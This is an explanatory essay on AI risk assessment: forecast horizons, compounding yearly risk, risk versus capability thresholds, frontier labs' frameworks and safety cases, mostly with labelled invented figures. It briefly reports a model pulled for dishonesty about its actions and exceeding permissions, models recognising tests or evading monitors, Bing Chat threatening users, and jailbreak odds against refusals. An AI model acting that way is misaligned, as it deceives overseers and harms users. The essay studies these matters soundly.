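Measure 1.1 of the Code covers a longer time horizon. The developer defines risk tiers, or levels of danger, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and must state its assumptions. Suppose the network model's tier covers models that help with single steps of an attack, and the next tier covers models that carry out whole attacks alone. The developer might estimate a 10% chance of having a model in the next tier by the end of 2027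 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028 (invented figures).

Such an estimate covers only the developer's own models, and it predicts when they will gain an ability, not when that ability will cause harm. The Code lets developers use forecasts they produce together, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed combining their estimates into an industry view. An average could be misleading. If three developers expect to reach the next tier in 2027, 2029 and 2031, the average is 2029, but the first model at that tier is expected in 2027.

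The survey by Saeri and colleagues used a five-year horizon, which is long enough for a new ability to spread. But a five-year total doesn't show whether the danger comes in the first year or the fifth. The problem is worse for forecasts that run to 2100. The Persuasion Tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by then. That is about 0.04% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from the 2022 tournament. But the same 3% could fall almost entirely before 2040 or after 2080, and the difference matters to a government planning next year's budget.

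### How a yearly risk adds up

A constant 1% chance of a catastrophe each year comes to 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9% over five years and 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26% over thirty. (Adding up the years would give 30%, which is the expected number of catastrophes, 0.3, and not the chance of having any.)

Risks from AI may not stay constant. Suppose a risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every year. Over seven years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

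1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968 × 0.936) ≈ 12%

If the risk had stayed at 0.1% a year, the total over seven years would be 0.7%. About half of the 12% comes from the seventh year, which an assessor who stopped at six years would miss.

The choice of horizon can also reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose, with new invented figures, that a long blackout has a constant 1% chance each year. Suppose also that the network model puts a hidden flaw into many companies' software. The flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in the first year, and this chance doubles each year as more companies use the model. Both disasters would do the same damage.

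| Horizon | Blackout | Hidden flaw | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.1% | Blackout |
| 3 years | 3.0% | 0.7% | Blackout |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 3.1% | Blackout |
| 7 years | 6.8% | 12.2% | Hidden flaw |

Two assessors who agree on every yearly probability would still advise the developer to work on different problems if one used a five-year time horizon and the other a seven-year one.

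The longer horizon depends more on the assumption about growth, so it isn't automatically better. A 0.1% yearly risk can't keep doubling every year, because it would pass 100% in the eleventh year. If companies stopped adopting the model after five years and the yearly risk stayed at 1.6%, the seven-year total for the hidden flaw would be about 6.1%, and the blackout would remain the larger risk.

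When a harm is frequent, the time horizon mostly affects whether a remedy seems worth its price. The retailer's hiring tool costs the women it wrongly rejects about $288,000 a year in lost pay. A $500,000 repair (an invented price) would cost more than one year of those losses but much less than five years of them, which total about $1.44 million.

### Harms that build up gradually

Fault trees and event trees describe harm as an event that happens at a particular moment. This works well for a blackout but not for job loss caused by AI, where thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer people, often for good reasons, and the harm depends on how quickly others create new work. Power also concentrates gradually. A government can easily cancel its first contract with a dominant AI company but would struggle to cancel its fiftieth, though no single contract causes the harm.

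*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible collapse. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as when an AI system far more capable than people pursues a harmful goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

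This could happen on a smaller scale as dependence on AI grows. Suppose a region's power companies employ 100 engineers who can restart the grid by hand, and need 50 of them to restore power within days. As AI systems take over the routine work, the companies let the number of engineers fall by 10% a year (all figures are invented). After six years 53 are left, and an attack would cause a two-day blackout. A year later there are only 48, and the same attack would cause a blackout lasting weeks. An assessor who drew a new fault tree each year could record the shortage of engineers, but the tree wouldn't show why the shortage was growing or when it would start to matter.

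Kasirzadeh therefore turns to systems analysis, which studies how parts of a system affect one another over time. A small disturbance spreads through connections between the parts, and feedback can amplify it until the whole system changes abruptly. In one of her feedback loops, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

She illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and hijacked household devices attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. People distrust official warnings about the attacks, for example, because so much of what they see is fake.

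The scenario is a thought experiment, so it is a weak basis for estimating a probability. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. The hypothesis is also hard to test before a collapse, since almost any bad news could count as part of the build-up. Societies recover from many disruptions, and her diagram of the process allows for this. An assessor would have to say beforehand what would count as recovery, such as the power companies training engineers faster than they lose them.

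Her argument still exposes a gap in how assessors sort risks. They usually list discrimination, misinformation and job loss separately from existential risks, so they don't ask whether the first group could make the second more likely. An assessor can ask this without believing that civilisation will collapse, because a loss of engineers makes a blackout worse in any case.

For a gradual harm, an assessor can forecast a level instead of the chance of an event. The entry for the power companies could read "40 to 70 engineers able to restart the grid in 2031" and list below that how many the companies train and lose each year. Anyone can check this forecast in 2031, and the companies can act on it long before the number reaches 50.

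### Preparing for more than one future

Planners often use a set of scenarios when nobody can give a reliable probability for a distant year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models did the primary drafting under the direction of RAND researchers. The report compares AI planning with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability because the war is plausible, would matter greatly and would demand a lot of them.

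The network model's developer could write three scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls and criminals slowly learn to use today's models. In the second, the best models carry out whole attacks alone, but only a few companies have them. In the third, anyone can download such a model. Refusals and account bans help in the first two scenarios and hardly at all in the third. Spare transformers help in all three, so the case for buying them doesn't depend on which scenario is right.

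A scenario set has no probabilities, so readers may treat every scenario as equally likely or remember only the most vivid one. The set also has to cover a wide enough range of outcomes. If even its slowest scenario assumes rapid progress, plans based on the set won't account for a stall.

Planners then need to know which scenario they are in. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing leading indicators, which are measurements that change before harm occurs, and deciding in advance which readings will trigger a reassessment. Their examples include AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any scenario in which powerful AI is decades away.

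Few measurements are available to support such triggers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines public data on 62 selected AI systems. Many forecasts relate the computing power used in training to what a model can do, but only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of that computing power and a measurement from METR's time-horizon programme. METR uses "time horizon" in a different sense, to mean the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

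None of the 35 systems that anyone can download had a METR measurement. A trigger tied only to METR's figures could therefore fail to go off in the developer's third scenario, where it matters most. Costa also traces 73% of the quantitative results in the sample to the METR programme, so an error in the programme's methods could affect most of those results at once.

An indicator can also change because the test has changed. METR replaced its first set of tasks with a second, and Costa compared the seven systems measured on both. A doubling on the first set corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the second, with a 95% range of roughly 2.0 to 2.6. A planner who joined the two series could mistake part of that difference for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to establish the size of the effect.

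### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how the risk would differ under two policies, because a government can't tell from a forecast of a 20% chance whether any action would change it. The epidemic forecasts described earlier took this form, giving the risk with and without screening of DNA orders.

Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition is itself a sign of danger. Suppose regulators delay a model's release in 80% of dangerous situations and 20% of calm ones, and the two situations are equally likely. These are the invented chances of a blackout:

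| Situation | With a delay | Without a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4% | 6% |
| Calm | 0.5% | 1% |
| Both together | 3.3% | 2.0% |

A delay lowers the risk in both situations. But regulators mostly delay models in dangerous situations, so a correct forecast of the chance of a blackout would be 3.3% with a delay and 2.0% without one. A minister who read only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that delays cause blackouts.

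The remedy is to ask about each situation separately, but the number of questions grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far more than a panel of experts could answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an account of conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that AI forecasters might be able to answer that many, though when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers now use a computer strategy game because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened, which is impossible with a real event such as a blackout.

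### Whether future harm should count for less

Economists usually give a future loss less weight than the same loss today. At a discount rate of r a year, they divide a loss t years away by (1 + r)^t. At 3%, a $40 billion blackout in 30 years counts as about $16.5 billion. This makes sense for money, because $16.5 billion invested now at 3% would grow to about $40 billion by then.

The case against discounting is strongest for deaths. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,000 deaths today would outweigh 19,000 deaths a century from now. Lives can't be invested to produce more lives later, and dying will matter as much to people in a hundred years as it does to people today. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that there is no ethical justification for valuing wellbeing less merely because it comes later.

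This objection doesn't rule out discounting because future people may never exist. The Stern Review, a 2006 climate change report for the British government, used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. Even that small rate implies nearly a 10% chance that humanity won't survive a century. Someone assessing extinction risk can't simply borrow such a rate, because the chance of extinction is what they are trying to estimate.

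Discounting hardly affects most AI assessments. Over five years, a 3% rate reduces a loss by 14%, which is trivial compared with tenfold differences between experts' probability estimates. Discounting becomes decisive for harms near the end of the century. Assessors who report such harms should give the undiscounted expected harm in each period, so that readers can discount financial losses at the rate they think right without also discounting deaths.

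### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

A risk assessment that looks more than a few months ahead depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three sets of test questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The same forecasters had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

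AI progress overtook later forecasts even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set. That was five of only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Earlier systems had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

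The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters predicted the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80% success, on METR's measure, by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

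Some forecasts have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One forecaster in that survey, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had expected somewhat higher test scores than AI systems achieved.

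Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for the misses. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field changing this fast. Or the misses may be a single mistake, because progress on one test tends to come with progress on others. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results from the 2022 tournament would happen if they were independent, but the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, if one cause drove them all.

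One shared mistake is therefore much more plausible than four separate ones. But the forecasters who answered in late 2025 and April 2026 had already seen progress exceed earlier expectations, and many of them still guessed too low. A developer that relies on such forecasts should at least test what happens to its plans if the next risk tier arrives in half the expected time.

Forecasts of distant dates are harder to score and have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes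 after 2065, a range too wide for any single plan to fit both ends.

### How quickly an assessment ages

The length of task that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite from early 2025. More recently the pace has increased. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time for METR's 80% measure at about four months. These rates imply the following growth after an assessment:

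| Time since the assessment | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | About 380 times | About 33,000 times |

By the Code's next yearly review, the best models could be completing tasks eight times as long as they could at the previous one. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. The five-year row is mainly a reason to doubt forecasts that extend either trend that far.

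Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to task length. In the fault tree for the blackout, even a model certain to write working attack code would raise the total only to 10 per thousand, because the other steps would not change. But a model that can work alone for a day might also help attackers get past the power companies' defences. The old tree has no figure for that, so the developer would have to estimate the step again.

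Full assessments take too long to repeat every few weeks. SaferAI's researchers needed up to a month for a single risk model. The Code allows for this by separating the full assessment, which a developer carries out before release and after certain changes, from lighter tests at trigger points. A developer can define those points by time, training compute, or the number of people with access. For the network model, the developer could run a short set of attack tasks every month and revisit the fault tree whenever the model completes tasks twice as long as before, which would happen about three times a year if task length doubles every four months.

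## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Suppose the developer has updated its fault tree and still estimates the yearly chance of a long blackout at 3.7 per thousand, including 2.7 per thousand from its network model. It now has to decide whether this risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators have published numerical limits for such decisions. AI developers mostly haven't, and instead use limits on what a model can do.

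### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

European and American rules for large aircraft require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure came from accident records, which showed that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible faults of this kind and divided the resulting rate, one in ten million, equally among them.

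The limit therefore applies to one fault in one hour of flight. A hypothetical fleet that flew 50 million hours a year with every fault exactly at the limit would still lose about five aircraft a year. AI has no obvious counterpart to the flight-hour. If a model held a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day.

According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American nuclear operators must show that each reactor's annual chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and its annual chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. Both countries have long experience with reactors, so the difference probably reflects how much risk each is willing to accept.

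British regulators rely less on fixed limits. The UK's Health and Safety Executive set out three bands of risk in a study of nuclear power stations and later applied them to industry in general. If a plant gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the risk is normally intolerable. Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

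The developer could apply ALARP to the network model. At 2.7 per thousand, a $40 billion blackout (the invented loss used earlier) has an expected cost of $108 million a year. A safeguard that halved the added risk would save an expected $54 million a year. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit (also invented), the developer would have to adopt the safeguard unless it cost more than $162 million a year. That limit depends on the 2.7 per thousand estimate, which rests partly on judgment. A developer that thought the risk was ten times smaller could reject the same safeguard if it cost more than about $16 million a year.

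The bands also measure the risk to one person, so they can understate the risk of an accident that kills many people. Suppose the blackout would kill 1,000 people in a region of a million. Each resident's yearly chance of dying because of the model would be 2.7 in a million, near the bottom of the middle band. To cover such accidents, the Health and Safety Executive added a criterion in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The agency regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.2 per thousand. The network model contributes 2.7 per thousand, more than 13 times that limit.

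The comparison is rough because the British criterion applies to a single industrial site, whose neighbours gain jobs and tax revenue from it. A model can harm people in countries where nobody uses it. But a model may also benefit far more people than a chemical plant does, so a government could reasonably accept more risk.

California's SB 53 uses almost the same size of accident, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but gives no frequency. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also gives a size but no frequency.

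A numerical limit can be too weak even when an employer can count the harm. US federal guidelines adopted in 1978 treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. In the invented audit, 88% of qualified women and 92% of qualified men got past the retailer's screening. The ratio is 0.96, so on these figures the tool passes easily, even though it wrongly rejects 240 more women a year than it would at the men's rate.

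### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a given harm over a given period, unlike a capability threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds and instead used capabilities to define what was too dangerous to release.

The main reason for using capability thresholds is practical. Aircraft regulators had accident rates to start from, and engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for attacks with AI models. A developer can, however, test before release whether its model writes working attack code, and two laboratories that run the same test should get similar results. A capability threshold also gives a company under commercial pressure less room to assume that there are few attackers or that defenders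 are competent.

Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies set the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and that companies must show they meet it. AI developers largely write their own rules. A company may be reluctant to publish the chance of mass death that it considers acceptable, whereas an agency can at least claim to weigh that chance on the public's behalf. Governments have often set such limits only after a disaster. For example, the United States passed its Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

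AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but warned that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective assessments. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

A measure can also be easy to calculate but only loosely connected to harm. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity combined with other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically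 gives the correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how well they plan an attack. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

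OpenAI has two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and they roughly follow the difference between known and possible risks. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing kind of danger. A "Critical" one creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can do either of these things:

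- find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Before release, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI gives no probability at which a risk counts as sufficiently minimised. It can weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a similar model with less protection, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective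 than that developer.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

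OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after an earlier security incident, then continued smaller runs under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, and released it to vetted customers.

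The highest rating delayed Astra's release but didn't prevent it. The framework allows this once safeguards are sufficient, but outsiders can't easily check whether Astra's were. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been too low.

A model's refusal rate alone is a poor measure of the remaining risk. If a model refuses 91.5% of an attacker's attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors high-risk accounts.

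OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the most dangerous level. It had not finished the update when it rated Astra, so it was still working out the safeguards for that level when it needed them.

Anthropic has moved part of the way towards estimating risk. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold had to meet a set standard of protection. The policy still contains capability thresholds, including for help with new chemical or biological weapons. Since February 2026, however, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. This approach suits dangers that several models create together. Anthropic's summary of the changes gives no figure above which the total risk would be unacceptable.

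Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require a pause. By December it had decided to delay the early training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company looks for early signs that a model is approaching a threshold. Before releasing a model that has reached one, it reviews a safety case (an argument that the model is safe enough). For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were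 inadequate.

A developer may also find a model unacceptable for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and exceeded its permissions more often, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi.

### Where the two kinds of threshold disagree

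Suppose the network model's developer adopts both kinds of threshold. The model crosses the capability threshold if it can write working attack code for power companies' control computers. It crosses the risk threshold if it adds more than 1 per thousand to the yearly chance of a long blackout. The table applies both thresholds to four invented situations, using the earlier fault tree.

| Situation | Capability threshold | Added risk per thousand per year | Risk threshold |
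|---|---|---|---|
| The model can write the code, and anyone can get it to do so | Crossed | 9.0 | Exceeded |
| It can write the code, but safeguards leave attackers only a 5% chance of getting it | Crossed | 0.45 | Met |
| The same safeguards, but the chance of a transformer shortage rises from 20% to 60% | Crossed | 1.35 | Exceeded |
| It can't write the code, but it makes attacks easier to organise, so the chance that a group tries rises from 20% to 60% | Not crossed | 2.0 | Exceeded |

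In the second situation, a developer that treated its capability threshold as a ban would withhold a model whose added risk is within the limit. OpenAI's rule would allow the release because it takes safeguards into account. Unlike the risk threshold, though, the rule's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify whether a 5% chance is low enough.

The transformer shortage triples the added risk without changing the model, so repeating the capability tests would not reveal the increase. The fourth model would also pass those tests, because it increases the number of attackers rather than giving them code. A developer could add a threshold for planning ability, but only after someone had thought of this way a model could add risk.

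These are good reasons to prefer a risk threshold, but only if the estimates are good enough to use. The fault tree's 20% chance that a group tries to attack is based only on judgment. If credible values run from 5% to 50%, the added risk in the second situation runs from 0.11 to 1.1 per thousand, a range that includes the limit. A developer that wants to release the model can argue for 10% and stay under the limit. It would have a harder time denying that the model can write certain code if testers have seen it do so.

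### Deriving one from the other, with a safety margin

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that a company first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. The company has to state how much risk it is willing to accept, but not every release depends on a disputed probability estimate.

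In the fault tree, for example, the model would add 9 per thousand to the risk if attackers could certainly get the code from it. The added risk is proportional to the chance that they can, so it stays within 1 per thousand as long as that chance is at most 1/9, or about 11%. The developer would look for the test result at which it could no longer be confident that the chance was below 11%, and require stronger safeguards from that point on. By the same method, the developer could accept a model that helps with planning until the chance that a group tries reaches 40%, double the original 20%.

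But the two limits are too high for a model that reaches both. Such a model would raise the total to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 4 per thousand. (The 0.2 for the code combines the 11% from the model with the 10% from other sources.) The model would then add 3 per thousand, three times what the developer meant to allow, without crossing either limit. Developers that set a separate threshold for each capability therefore need to check combinations of capabilities, or divide the permitted risk between the capabilities, much as aircraft regulators do.

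The EU's Code of Practice permits this kind of combination. Its risk tiers use capabilities, and developers may add risk estimates. Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for three kinds of error:

- the danger may grow after the assessment, for example because users find better tools for the model;
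- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because attackers get round them.

Suppose the developer reaches its limit when the model can complete attack tasks that take an expert 12 hours. Before the next assessment, new tools could double the length of the tasks the model can complete, and the testers may have underestimated that length by a factor of 1.5. The developer should then act when tests show the model completing tasks of 12 / (2 × 1.5) = 4 hours. It would need to lower this threshold further to allow for safeguards that fail.

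The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum, and developers have found margins hard to justify. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer so that a model could grow considerably between tests without reaching a dangerous level unnoticed. In 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. A developer in that position can still choose a wide margin, but it will be partly guessing.

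### Safety cases

A threshold gives the developer something to compare a model with, and a safety case is meant to show whether the evidence supports that comparison. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British nuclear operators submit safety cases to their regulator and update them when they change a plant.

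A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support the release of a dangerous model, including that malicious users can't get past its refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. The network model's developer could use these to justify the 5% in the table (all figures are invented):

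| Claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds less than 1 per thousand a year to the risk of a long blackout | The fault tree and the two claims below | The chance that a group tries is a guess |
| Attackers have at most a 25% chance of gaining access | Identity checks on 500 customers | Attackers could steal a customer's account |
| Attackers with access have at most a 20% chance of getting working code | Tests of refusals and monitoring | The testers used new accounts, which monitors watch more closely |

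Multiplying 25% by 20% gives a 5% chance of getting the code, and the added risk is 0.45 per thousand. But the two objections are connected, because an attacker who steals a trusted account will also face weaker monitoring. If that raises the 20% to 60%, the chance of getting the code becomes 15% and the added risk 1.35 per thousand, so the main claim fails. A reviewer who read two separate test reports could easily miss this connection.

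A safety case still needs a threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. Without the figure of 1 per thousand, the reviewer above couldn't tell whether 1.35 is a failure.

Most proposals concern release, but a capable model can do damage while its developer is still training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was working towards. It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new and complex behaviour.

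The guidelines say developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should also hide the model's written reasoning from the software that grades it. Otherwise, training could reward reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the monitors that read it less useful. The guidelines do not cover internal use or public release.

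IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But colleagues who read the same document and want the same model to succeed tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI proposes to counter this by holding the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, whereas a British nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that doesn't profit from the plant.

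By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. For the network model, a research-stage review would have to cover the fourth kind of risk in the specimen register, a model that attacks machines outside its task, before the developer had any customers to vet.

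## Dividing effort between known and possible risks

A risk threshold applies to one risk at a time. It doesn't help a government decide which of two unacceptable risks to reduce first.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same (all figures are invented). Measure A would pay for audits of hiring tools and save wrongly rejected applicants $50 million a year in lost pay. Measure B would limit who can use models that are good at attacking computer networks, which would halve the chance of an attack costing $100 billion. Nobody has ever carried out an attack that costly.

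If p is the yearly chance of the attack without measure B, the measure saves an expected

0.5 × p × $100 billion

a year. This equals $50 million when p is 0.1%, so B is the better buy above that probability and A is the better buy below it. If credible estimates of p run from 0.01% to 1%, B is worth anything from $5 million to $500 million a year.

### The evidence dilemma

The government could wait until someone narrows that range, but waiting is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

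In the example, if p is 1% and the government waits five years, it accepts about a 4.9% chance of losing $100 billion, roughly half of which it could have avoided. But if it acts at once and criminals can soon download an equally good model elsewhere, it will have paid for limits that don't stop them.

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers keep to themselves. They find similar gaps for some known harms. For example, people have documented many AI-generated scams and non-consensual sexual images, but there is little systematic data on how common they are.

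The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable systems and leaves bias, which the 2025 edition covered, to other assessments. An official who wants to compare bias with those risks therefore needs another source for information on bias.

### Act on demonstrated harm first

One approach is to address demonstrated harms before possible ones. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

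A government that follows this rule chooses A. One advantage is that it can check the results by counting the wrongful rejections again after a year of audits. If it limited network models instead, it would probably see no attack in a year, but even at the highest estimate of p, there would be a 99% chance of no attack without the limits. The rule also stops people from winning public money merely by describing a frightening scenario.

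Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the existing evidence is biased towards certain harms. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and a language model's openly hostile statements about a group are easier to spot than the subtle associations that remain after developers train those statements away.

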